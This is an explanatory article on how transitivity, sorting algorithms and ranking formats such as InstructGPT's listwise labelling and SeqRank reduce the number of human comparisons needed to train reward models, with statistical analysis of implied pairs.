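# Using transitivity to collect human preference rankings with fewer comparisons

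## How a few comparisons determine a whole ranking

In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two items is better. Researchers use these comparisons to rank things that have no agreed unit of measurement, such as the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer or the quality of a medical scan. Ten items form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and each pair a person judges takes time and usually money. But most of these comparisons are unnecessary if the person's preferences are consistent. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, so a system can infer the third answer from the first two. Sorting algorithms from computer science use this inference systematically and can rank a hundred items with fewer than 600 comparisons.

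### Why AI developers collect comparisons

Much of the recent work on this problem comes from training AI systems. A developer may want a language model to give helpful answers, or a robot to open a drawer smoothly, but be unable to write a formula for "helpful" or "smoothly". Lambert's introduction to the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes human preference data as a stand-in for the objective that developers cannot write down. Comparisons are a convenient form for this data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find it far easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to give each a calibrated score.

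From the comparisons the developer fits a reward model, a model (usually a neural network) that gives each item a score. Further training then pushes the AI system towards outputs with high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. According to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its standard form in 1952. The chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores $u_i$ and $u_j$:

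$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}} = \sigma(u_i - u_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An item that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same number to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero.

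In a reward model for a language model, the score is a function $r(x, y)$ of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training minimises the loss

$$L(r) = -\sum_{k} \log \sigma\big(r(x_k, y_k^+) - r(x_k, y_k^-)\big)$$

where $y_k^+$ is the response that the person chose in comparison $k$ and $y_k^-$ is the one they turned down. A pair contributes almost nothing when the chosen response already scores far higher, about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and steadily more as the model gets the order more badly wrong. Where people may also declare a tie, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, count it as half a win for each side. Because $r$ takes the text itself as its input, the finished model can score responses that nobody has compared.

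The computation costs little compared with paying people. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put human preference data at about $1.30 per sample, against one to two cents when one language model writes the responses and another judges them. They estimated the human figure by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill by its number of samples and taking the low end of the range. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected its own data, reports a lower cost of 10 to 70 cents per pair. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes, and a team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At those rates, comparing every pair among 100 items would take the team about two weeks and cost between $500 and $3,500.

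One option is to have machines label the data instead of people. Banerjee and colleagues found that machine-labelled data matched or beat human data at every budget where they tried both. With $13,000 of human data, however, two of their three models became more helpful than they had with any amount of synthetic data. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. A developer who still wants human judgement can instead try to learn more from each answer.

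### Implied pairs

Transitivity means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Choi and colleagues extend it to ties, so if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C.

Suppose a person judges four responses and gives three answers: A over B, B over C, and C over D. Transitivity implies A over C, B over D, and A over D. These are implied pairs, whose order the system infers without asking the person. The three answers therefore produce six ordered pairs, or two pairs per answer. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced this ratio as feedback efficiency. A companion measure, items per answer, divides the number of distinct items by the number of answers, which gives 4/3, or about 1.33, in this example. Choi and colleagues call this second measure sample diversity.

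The conventional way to collect comparisons is to draw two new items for every question, so each answer yields one pair and covers two items. Any method that relies on transitivity has to reuse items, so it yields more pairs per answer but covers fewer distinct items.

The four-item example also relied on a lucky choice of questions. If the three questions had been A or B, A or C, and A or D, the answers would have implied nothing about the order of B, C and D. For a method that compares each new item only with the previous one, such as SeqRank, the number of implied pairs depends on the order in which the items arrive.

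People must directly compare every two items that are adjacent in the final ranking, because there is no third item between them from which to infer their order. Ranking $n$ items without ties therefore takes at least $n - 1$ comparisons. Adjacent items tend to be the closest in quality and the hardest to judge, so the comparisons that transitivity saves are mostly easy ones.

### The fewest answers a ranking can need

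A set of $n$ items has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n!$ possible orders ($1 \times 2 \times \dots \times n$). Each yes-or-no answer splits the remaining orders into two groups and rules out one group. So $k$ answers can distinguish at most $2^k$ orders, and distinguishing all $n!$ takes at least $\log_2(n!)$ answers in the worst case. Four items have 24 orders, and $\log_2 24$ is about 4.58, so some orders require five answers.

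The same lower bound applies to the average number of comparisons when all orders are equally likely, because finding the right order takes $\log_2(n!)$ bits of information and a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit. A procedure can use fewer comparisons for some orders, as in the example with three answers, but only by using more for others. For large $n$ the bound is roughly $n \log_2 n - 1.44n$, which grows far more slowly than the number of pairs.

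| Items | Pairs | Lower bound, $\log_2(n!)$ rounded up | Binary insertion, worst case | Pairs per answer | Items per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 25 | 1.8 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 215 | 237 | 5.2 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 573 | 8.6 | 0.17 |

The last two columns show the worst case for binary insertion. The saving is less than half with ten items and 88% with a hundred. A better procedure could not improve on the 88% by much, because at the two larger sizes binary insertion needs at most about a tenth more comparisons than the lower bound.

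However, ranking covers far fewer responses with the same number of comparisons. With 300 comparisons, a developer could have people judge 600 different responses in independent pairs. The same number would fully rank only 60 responses, though that ranking gives 1,770 ordered pairs.

The bound assumes two possible answers and no ties. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022) had two raters sort 50 brain scans and let them answer "no difference". The raters needed 206 and 211 answers, slightly fewer than the 215 in the table. This is consistent with the bound because an answer with three possible outcomes can carry more than one bit, and the raters don't have to order tied items.

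### Three ways to sort

Binary insertion builds the ranking one item at a time. The person compares a new item with the middle item of the list so far. If the new item wins, the next comparison is with the middle of the upper half, otherwise with the middle of the lower half, and so on until only one position is left. Each answer halves the candidate positions, so even a list of 99 items takes a newcomer after at most seven answers. OpenDSA, an online computer science textbook, works through the case of five items: one answer places the second item, two place the third, two the fourth and at most three the fifth, eight in all. (The best known procedure for five items needs seven.) The general worst case is

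$$n\lceil \log_2 n \rceil - 2^{\lceil \log_2 n \rceil} + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. OEIS, the online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists the resulting numbers with a reference to Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*.

Merge sort starts from many short ranked lists and joins them two at a time. To merge two lists, the person compares only their leading items. The winner moves to the merged list, the next item in its old list takes its place, and the comparison repeats. Suppose one list ranks A over C and the other ranks B over D. The person picks A over B, then B over C, then C over D, and the merged order is A, B, C, D. Including the two answers that ordered the short lists, this takes five answers for six pairs, and only A over D is inferred. In the worst case, a whole merge sort needs as many comparisons as binary insertion. However, several people can merge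 different lists at the same time, whereas in binary insertion each question about a new item depends on the previous answer.

In quicksort, the system picks one item, usually at random, and the person compares every other item with it. That splits the items into a better group and a worse group, and the same step then repeats within each group. No item in the better group is ever compared with one in the worse group, because transitivity through the chosen item settles their order. On average quicksort needs about 24 answers for 10 items, 259 for 50 and 648 for 100. If the chosen item is the best or worst of its group every time, each split separates only that item from the rest, and the person ends up judging every pair. But all the comparisons with one chosen item can be requested at the same time.

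Choi and colleagues chose binary insertion for their robot experiments because it needs fewer comparisons than the alternatives to add new items to a list that is already ranked.

### What an implied pair adds

A hundred ranked items give a developer 4,950 training pairs from at most 573 answers. The system computes the implied pairs from answers it already has, so they add no information about the person, and the number of pairs per answer doesn't measure how much the developer has learned about anyone's preferences. If transitivity holds, there is no point in asking about an implied pair, because the answer is already certain. Asking would be worthwhile if transitivity fails, since the implied pair may then be false.

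Adding the implied pairs to a reward model's training data may still change the fitted model. Suppose each of the four items A to D has its own Bradley–Terry score, and the loss includes a mild penalty on large scores (0.05 times the sum of their squares). Some penalty of this kind is necessary because the top item in a ranking without contradictions wins all its comparisons, and such an item has no finite best-fitting score, as Fang and colleagues point out. Fitted to the three answers alone, the model gives B a 75% chance of beating C, and A's score is 3.9 above D's. Adding the three implied pairs raises these figures to 81% and 4.6. The order stays the same, but the fitted preferences are stronger even though the person has given no new answers.

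Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss amounts to minimising the mismatch between the preference rates in the data and those of the model, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. Adding pairs implied by transitivity changes these weights. If some set of scores fits the true preference rates exactly, the weights make no difference given enough data. If no set of scores fits exactly, the weights affect which pairs the model gets right.

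Choi and colleagues argue that the change should help because a model trained on A over C, as well as A over B and B over C, can learn that A's lead over C is larger than B's. In the Bradley–Terry model, this already follows from the two neighbouring pairs because the leads add up. I would therefore attribute any benefit to the new weights or to the way a neural network trains on limited data, but only experiments can show whether there is one.

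Implied pairs also make the training examples depend on one another, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, while standard learning theory assumes independent examples. An analyst who treated all 4,950 pairs as separate answers would be much too sure of the resulting scores.

### Errors in the answers

People misread, tire and change their minds, so the same question can get different answers. This random error is called noise, and sorting can multiply its effects. For example, a person might be inserting an item that belongs in tenth place into a ranked list of 99. They first compare it with the item in 50th place and wrongly prefer that item, so the search moves to the lower half. Even if every later answer is correct, the new item ends up just below the 50th. The one wrong answer puts 41 pairs in the wrong order, 40 of which were implied rather than compared directly.

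The data does not reveal the mistake. *TSSort* (2016), which proposes a sorting method for human judges, points out that many modern sorts cannot detect a faulty comparison because they make no unnecessary ones. Only the skipped comparisons could have produced a contradiction.

How much repetition helps depends on the kind of noise. In the model of *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), each answer is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, independently each time a question is asked, so the system can repeat a question and take the majority answer. If single answers are wrong 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five 0.9%. But asking each question five times raises the number of answers needed to rank 100 items from 573 to 2,865, more than half the number needed to ask every pair once, and about five of the majorities would still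 be wrong. Better algorithms repeat questions only where answers conflict, which keeps the total number of answers proportional to $n \log n$.

Noise can also be persistent, meaning that the person makes the same error every time the question comes up, perhaps because one response looks authoritative but contains a mistake they cannot spot. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018) study this case in *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*. Asking again doesn't help, and no algorithm can guarantee a perfect ranking. The best possible guarantee is that every item lands within a constant multiple of $\log n$ places of its true position. Their algorithm achieves this in time proportional to $n \log n$, as long as errors are rare enough. The model also covers independent noise when the budget allows only one answer per pair, because whether an error would recur doesn't matter if the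 question is never repeated.

Human answers probably mix the two kinds. Preferences also drift during labelling and depend on context and framing, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*.

Once answers are noisy, transitivity needs a version in terms of probabilities. The most common is strong stochastic transitivity. Write $p_{AB}$ for the chance that A beats B. If $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half, the condition requires

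$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter and fixes the last figure at about 78%. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports that such rigid relationships often fail in real data, while strong stochastic transitivity usually holds.

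The weaker condition is the one that matters to someone who relies on implied pairs. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it guarantees that A usually beats C, and that the person finds this choice at least as clear-cut as either of the other two. It doesn't protect against a single unlucky answer about A and B. It also doesn't always hold. Fang and colleagues cite rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other. No ranking or set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce such a cycle of preferences.

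## Ranking several responses at once: InstructGPT

With a sorting algorithm, a person compares two items at a time. A person can also see all the items together and put them in order. OpenAI used this second method for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Earlier reward models for summarisation had learned from comparisons of two outputs. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, then expanded each ranking into all its pairs, which gave 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

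OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. Each labeller first scored the responses separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it contained violent content. The labeller then saw all the responses to the prompt together and ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality and left the tied pairs out of the training data.

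The training set covered 33,207 prompts, which would give between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before removing ties. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, then used that model to train InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. That result reflects the whole training process, so it is only weak evidence on whether collecting rankings worked better than collecting separate pairs.

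### Nine texts to read

A labeller who ranks nine responses has nine texts to read. Judging the 36 pairs separately would involve 72 readings. By the sorting bound, a pairwise sort needs at least 19 comparisons in the worst case, or 38 readings, although people read a text faster when they have seen it before.

Ranking reduces how much the labeller has to read, but they still have to make the decisions, mentally instead of one click at a time. An order of nine items contains about as much information as 19 yes-or-no answers, so it is misleading to count the ranking as one answer that yields 36 pairs. Counted as 19 answers, it yields 1.9 pairs per answer, about the same as a good pairwise sort.

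Working the order out mentally also takes memory. To place the ninth text, the labeller must remember the other eight well enough to compare them, or reread some. The earlier scores probably help, because a response scored 6 rarely needs careful comparison with one scored 2. But with nine responses and seven possible scores, at least two responses must share a score, and the labeller has to separate them or declare a tie. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites psychological research on these limits, including a recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven options, which is fewer than the nine in OpenAI's longest lists.

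*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) found that ranking five options at a time generally gave better results than ranking three. However, the options in the sets of five were closer in true value (0.090 apart on average, versus 0.120 in the sets of three), which makes them easier to misorder.

Like the result of a sort, a finished ranking doesn't reveal a labeller's mistakes. It also can't contain cycles, because the labeller has to put the responses in order or declare ties, so the format imposes transitivity without testing it. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

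### Overfitting on correlated pairs

When OpenAI shuffled the extracted pairs from all prompts into one dataset, as if they had been collected separately, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. It matched the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between pairs from the same ranking. In a ranking of nine responses, each one appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling, the same text can contribute to eight separate updates. The reward model already tended to overfit when trained on the data more than once, and shuffling the pairs had much the same effect within one pass.

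The solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together. The model scores each response once, and all the pairs contribute to the same update. For one prompt $x$ with $K$ responses, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where the sum runs over all pairs, $y_w$ is the higher-ranked response of the pair and $y_l$ the lower-ranked one. This is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the pairs, so a ranking of nine responses has the same total weight as a ranking of four. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report that the change stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out data, though they give no figures. It also saved computation, because the model no longer had to process a response again for every pair.

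The experiment shows that 36 pairs from one ranking are not equivalent to 36 pairs of fresh responses, and the same caution applies to any sorting method. It doesn't show that implied pairs are worthless. If people had judged all 36 pairs directly, each of the nine texts would still have appeared in eight pairs, and shuffling could have caused the same trouble. OpenAI kept every implied pair in the final version but changed how it grouped them. It reports no comparison with a model trained on fewer pairs per ranking.

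Statisticians who need independent comparisons have to discard most of the pairs in a ranking. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which tests whether two groups of people have different preferences, uses only pairs that share no item, so a ranking of nine items yields four pairs instead of 36. This would be too strict for training a reward model, because correlated pairs can still provide some new information, though how much depends on how people produce rankings.

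### The Plackett–Luce model

The usual model of noisy rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $r_k$ is the score of the item in place $k$, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

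With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose $e^r$ is 3, 2 and 1 for responses A, B and C. The person picks A first with probability 3/6 and then B over C with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 1/3.

In this model, A ranks above C in 75% of rankings, the same rate at which A would beat C in a direct comparison, so the extracted pairs have the right preference rates. Dropping the implied pairs and training only on neighbours in the ranking would make the gap between A and C look too small, even with unlimited data. A and C tend to be neighbours when the person has ranked one of them unusually, so A beats C in only 69% of the rankings where they are neighbours.

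The model also gives a value for the whole ranking. When the responses are about equally good, choosing the best of $m$ items provides $2(1 - 1/m)$ times as much information about the scores as comparing two. Adding up the successive choices, a full ranking of $K$ responses is worth

$$2\left(K - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} - \dots - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

independent comparisons spread evenly over the same responses. To use all this information, the developer has to train on the probability of the whole ranking. Splitting the ranking into pairs and applying the Bradley–Terry loss loses a little, as the last column shows.

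| Responses ranked | Pairs extracted | Worth in independent comparisons, whole-ranking loss | Worth in independent comparisons, pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

So a ranking of nine responses gives about as much information as a dozen separate comparisons, if the model holds. Ranking still saves reading, because a dozen separate comparisons would mean reading 24 responses instead of nine. But treating all 36 pairs as independent would make the estimated variance of the scores less than a third of its true value.

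Most of the value comes from the order below first place. By the same formula, picking only the best of nine is worth 1.8 comparisons, and no larger set would bring this to 2. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves a related result for the task of finding a nearly best item: if people name only the winner of each set, larger sets don't improve the best achievable rate at which the number of questions grows. When people instead rank the top $m$ items of each set, the algorithms in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) need roughly $m$ times fewer questions to rank the whole collection. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues taught robots from human preferences. They asked people to rank the movements they saw because choosing only the best one would have lost the order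 of the others.

### Splitting the ranking or keeping it whole

Zhu and colleagues compared the two losses theoretically, assuming that the reward is a linear function of known features and that people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model. Under these assumptions, both OpenAI's method of splitting rankings into pairs and the whole-ranking loss converge to the true scores as the number of rankings grows, but the whole-ranking loss is more accurate with enough data. They found the same in simulations with lists of four and nine items, and the gap was larger for nine. The table above suggests that the gap is modest even for nine responses. If all nine are equally good, the pairwise loss needs about 14% more rankings to reach the same accuracy.

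Splitting a ranking into pairs treats dependent pairs as independent. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) explains that the pairwise model is wrong about the data as a whole, but that its best-fitting scores are still the true ones when the rankings are complete. For partial rankings, *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns that extracting every available pair with equal weight can leave an error that no amount of data removes. InstructGPT's rankings could contain ties, which OpenAI dropped, so the proof by Zhu and colleagues for strict rankings doesn't quite cover them.

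The error bounds that Zhu and colleagues proved shrink with more rankings but don't reflect any benefit from longer ones, and the bound for the whole-ranking loss even gets worse as lists grow. They suspected that their analysis was loose. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) addressed this in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) summarises their result: longer rankings can reduce the number of samples needed, provided that the system chooses informative items to rank. Lee and colleagues also found that splitting the rankings into pairs can be faster to compute and work better in practice than the whole-ranking loss. This weakens the case for switching to the whole-ranking loss, because Zhu and colleagues proved its advantage only in the limit of large amounts of data.

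Katkuri and colleagues compared the two losses using an AI model in place of human labellers. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing its task. The researchers then trained reward models on the rankings with either the pairwise loss or the whole-ranking loss. Across three tasks and three list lengths, the pairwise loss led to a higher average success rate in six of the nine comparisons and the whole-ranking loss in three. The largest gap was on the button-pressing task with lists of five, where the success rate was 26% with the whole-ranking loss and 7% with the pairwise loss. No difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but with only five training runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for either loss.

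The same experiment also tested ordinary pairs, with the same number of requests to the AI model. Robots in that condition succeeded 55% of the time, averaged over the three tasks. Rankings of five, which supply ten pairs per request instead of one, gave 54% with the whole-ranking loss and 48% with the pairwise loss. These averages are also noisy, but they don't suggest that ten times as many pairs made the reward model much better. *Listwise Reward Estimation*, the robot-learning method of Choi and colleagues, likewise trains on its ranked lists with a pairwise loss.

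### Comparing groups of items

A person can also produce many preference pairs at once by comparing two groups. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for this. The interface arranges video clips of a simulated robot in a circular tree, with similar clips next to each other. The user selects two groups, moves or removes clips that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour.

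This relies on inferring that if one group is better than another overall, every clip in it beats every clip in the other. That inference is different from transitivity, and it is safe only if the groups don't overlap in quality, which is why the user can edit them.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used the group interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each to teach a one-legged robot to hop forward. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the group interface, and 10.8% of these were wrong according to the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise interface. Robots trained with the group interface scored 61% higher on average, but with ten participants this difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the pairwise interface easier to use, and one who did well with both called the group interface "more cognitively demanding".

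The 86.7% is based on pairs that the system derived from the group judgements, so it overstates how much more information the participants gave. Kompatscher and colleagues also found that training often got stuck on poor behaviour when the system used every cross-group pair, such as all 64 pairs between two groups of eight clips. They settled on using only as many pairs as the larger group has clips, which is eight in this example.

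Their simulations support the same conclusion. When an algorithm chose the groups and the simulated user could supply as many preferences as the format allowed, group comparisons led to better average results than pairwise ones, but the difference was not significant. When the number of preferences was held equal, group comparisons did significantly worse, so a derived pair was less useful than a pair the simulated user had judged directly. Simulated users who chose the groups themselves did better than pairwise users even with equal numbers of preferences, but that difference was not significant either, and they had access to the true rewards when choosing.

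### Human rankings since InstructGPT

No leading AI developer appears to have published a comparable account in 2025 or 2026 of how it collected human rankings. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still uses InstructGPT and a 2023 project as its examples. It notes that ranking takes annotators more work than a pairwise choice but provides more information. It also describes a simpler way to get more information from each answer, by asking annotators whether the chosen response is slightly or significantly better.

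The human data behind Skywork-Reward-V2 came in pairs. Katkuri and colleagues suggest that pairs remain popular with human judges partly because people struggle to rank several options that differ only slightly. They expect longer lists to be more useful with AI judges, which can rank a whole list in one request and don't tire.

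## Comparing each new item with the last one or the best one: SeqRank

Someone who ranks nine responses has to keep all nine in mind. To spare people that work, Hwang and colleagues developed SeqRank, in which a person compares only two items at a time and a computer assembles the ranking. They designed it for teaching robots, so the items are short clips of a robot's movements, called segments.

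Each question after the first pairs a new segment with one the person has already seen, so a person who gives 20 answers watches 21 different segments, while separate pairs would take 40. Nobody has to remember a pair after judging it, so Hwang and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe the larger number as a load on memory in their conference slides.

### The chain and the tree

In each round of training, the robot practises and the system records what it does. SeqRank picks random segments from the stored recordings and asks the person a batch of questions. The reward model learns from the answers, and the robot practises again with the updated rewards.

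Each question compares a new segment, the challenger, with an old one, the defender. Hwang and colleagues propose two rules for choosing the defender. Under the sequential rule, the defender is always the previous segment, so the comparisons form a chain. Under the root rule, it is the best segment of the round so far. A challenger that wins ranks above everything the person has judged and becomes the new defender, while one that loses goes directly below the defender. This builds a tree with the best segment at its root.

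Hwang and colleagues illustrate both rules with ten segments whose true rewards, in order of arrival, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Under both rules, the person gives nine answers.

In the chain, transitivity adds pairs only within a stretch where the rewards keep rising or keep falling. The rewards rise from 2 to 5, fall to 1, rise to 8, fall through 6 and 4 to 3, then rise through 7 and 9 to 10. The falling stretch 8, 6, 4, 3 and the rising stretch 3, 7, 9, 10 each contain six pairs, three compared directly and three implied. With the three single steps at the start, the chain gives 15 of the 45 possible pairs.

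In the tree, the segment with reward 5 beats 2 and then 1 before losing to 8. 8 then beats 6, 4, 3 and 7 before losing to 9, which then loses to 10. At the end, 10 ranks above nine others, 9 above eight, 8 above seven, and 5 above two, for a total of 26 ranked pairs.

Of the tree's 26 pairs, 24 give the complete order of the top three segments and place them above the other seven. The tree orders only two of the 21 pairs among those seven. The chain's pairs are spread more evenly, but they don't show which segment is best, because segments 5, 8 and 10 each won every comparison they were in and no sequence of answers connects them.

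The chain's questions are the same whatever the answers, so a developer could send them all out at once, a practical advantage that Hwang and colleagues don't discuss. In the tree, the next question depends on whether the last challenger won. That dependence matters less as the tree grows, because the defender changes only about four times on average among 100 segments.

Both rules require control over which questions people get, so neither is much use for separate comparisons already collected. Other methods try to get more information from existing data. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, since a quick answer often indicates a strong preference. Because some people answer faster than others, it compares times only within groups of comparable answers, such as those from one annotator. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched the performance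 of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data.

### Why the tree approaches two pairs per answer

The average for the tree follows from one observation. When the $n$th segment arrives in random order, it has a $1/n$ chance of being the best so far. If it is, it ranks above all $n-1$ earlier segments and adds $n-1$ pairs. If it isn't, it adds only the pair with the defender. The average number of new pairs is therefore

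$$\frac{1}{n}(n-1) + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot 1 = 2 - \frac{2}{n}$$

Adding this up over all $M$ segments gives

$$2(M - H_M), \qquad H_M = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M}$$

Hwang and colleagues report this formula. Because $H_M$ grows only logarithmically, the number of pairs per answer, with $M-1$ answers, slowly approaches 2 as $M$ increases. It is 1.57 for ten segments and 1.92 for a hundred. Ten segments give 14.1 pairs on average, so the order in the example with 26 pairs was lucky.

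The number of pairs a tree yields per answer depends on the order in which the segments happen to arrive. If the best segment comes first, every later one loses to it and each answer yields only one pair, but if the segments arrive from worst to best, the tree gives the whole ranking. With 100 segments, the standard deviation is about 0.68 pairs per answer. It doesn't shrink in longer trees, because a single late winner can add a pair with every segment before it. Long chains vary much less, since they consist of many short stretches whose lengths average out.

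Hwang and colleagues also prove that, with high probability over many rounds, the tree yields at least 1 pair per answer and the chain at least 0.696. Neither limit is informative, because every answer supplies at least one pair.

### The chain's average is 1.437, not 1.392

Hwang and colleagues give a limit of $1/(e-2)$, or about 1.392, pairs per answer for the chain. The "39.2% higher" efficiency in their abstract comes from this limit. A direct count gives a slightly larger number.

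Take two segments that are $k$ places apart in the chain. The system knows their order only if all $k+1$ segments from one to the other are in steadily rising or steadily falling order. Those segments can come in $(k+1)!$ orders, of which two qualify, so the chance is $2/(k+1)!$. For neighbours this is 1, for segments two places apart 1/3, and for segments three places apart 1/12. A chain of $M$ segments has $M-k$ pairs at distance $k$, so the average total is

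$$\sum_{k=1}^{M-1} (M-k)\,\frac{2}{(k+1)!}$$

In a long chain, the number of pairs per answer approaches

$$2\left(\frac{1}{2!} + \frac{1}{3!} + \frac{1}{4!} + \dots\right) = 2(e-2) \approx 1.437$$

The formula can be checked by hand for four segments, which have 24 possible orders. Two of these rise or fall all the way and give six pairs each. Twelve contain one rising or falling stretch of three segments and give four pairs each. The other ten change direction at every step and give three pairs each. The total is 90 pairs, or 3.75 per order on average, which matches the formula.

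Hwang and colleagues instead calculate the average, $a_M$, from a recurrence:

$$a_M = 2 - \frac{2}{M!} + \sum_{j=2}^{M-1} \frac{2j}{(j+1)!}\; a_{M-j+1}$$

This agrees with the direct count for two and three segments, but it gives 3.72 for four. That can't be right, because an average of 3.72 over 24 orders would require a total of 89⅓ pairs, which isn't a whole number.

The fraction in the sum is correctly the chance that the first steady stretch contains exactly $j$ segments, and $2 - 2/M!$ is correctly the average number of pairs in that stretch. The difference arises from the factor $a_{M-j+1}$, which covers the rest of the chain, starting from the segment where the direction changed, and treats it as a fresh random order. But a segment that ends a rise tends to have a high reward, so the fall that follows tends to be longer than in a fresh random order. With four segments and a first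 stretch of two, the remaining three give 2.375 pairs on average, while the recurrence uses 2.333.

The correction favours SeqRank, since it raises the chain's limit from 39.2% to 43.7% above conventional comparison. It doesn't affect the experimental results. Choi and colleagues repeat the uncorrected figure in their own comparison of methods, though they got about 2.2 pairs per answer from the chain in an experiment that allowed ties.

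### More pairs, but less information

The tree yields more pairs than the chain, but its answers are easier to predict, so most of them carry far less than the maximum of one bit of information. A new segment beats the best of 99 others 1% of the time, so the answer to that comparison carries 0.08 bits on average.

The next table compares four ways to use 99 answers, assuming that the answers contain no errors and that every order is equally likely beforehand. The row for binary insertion shows that method's worst case.

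| Method | Different segments | Ordered pairs | Pairs per answer | Information in the answers, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 198 | 99 | 1.00 | 99 |
| Chain | 100 | 142 | 1.43 | 90 |
| Tree | 100 | 190 | 1.92 | 21 |
| Binary insertion | 26 | 325 | 3.28 | 88 |

The tree produces almost twice as many pairs as separate comparisons do, from about a fifth of the information, and nearly all of that information is about which segments are best. This may suit robot training, because the reward model mainly has to recognise improvements on the robot's best behaviour so far, and the exact order of its failures matters less. The table weights all information about the order equally, so it can't show which method trains the better robot.

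### What the bounds say about dependent pairs

To allow for the dependence between pairs that share a segment, Hwang and colleagues use a learning theory for dependent data. It limits the reward model's expected loss on new pairs, $R$, to its average loss on the training pairs, $\hat{R}$, plus a penalty:

$$R \le \hat{R} + C\sqrt{\frac{\Delta + 1}{S}}$$

Here $S$ is the number of training pairs collected over all rounds, and $\Delta$ is the largest number of other pairs that any single pair depends on. The factor $C$ depends on the number of segments per round and the confidence required. Implied pairs increase $S$, which reduces the penalty, but they also increase $\Delta$, which raises it.

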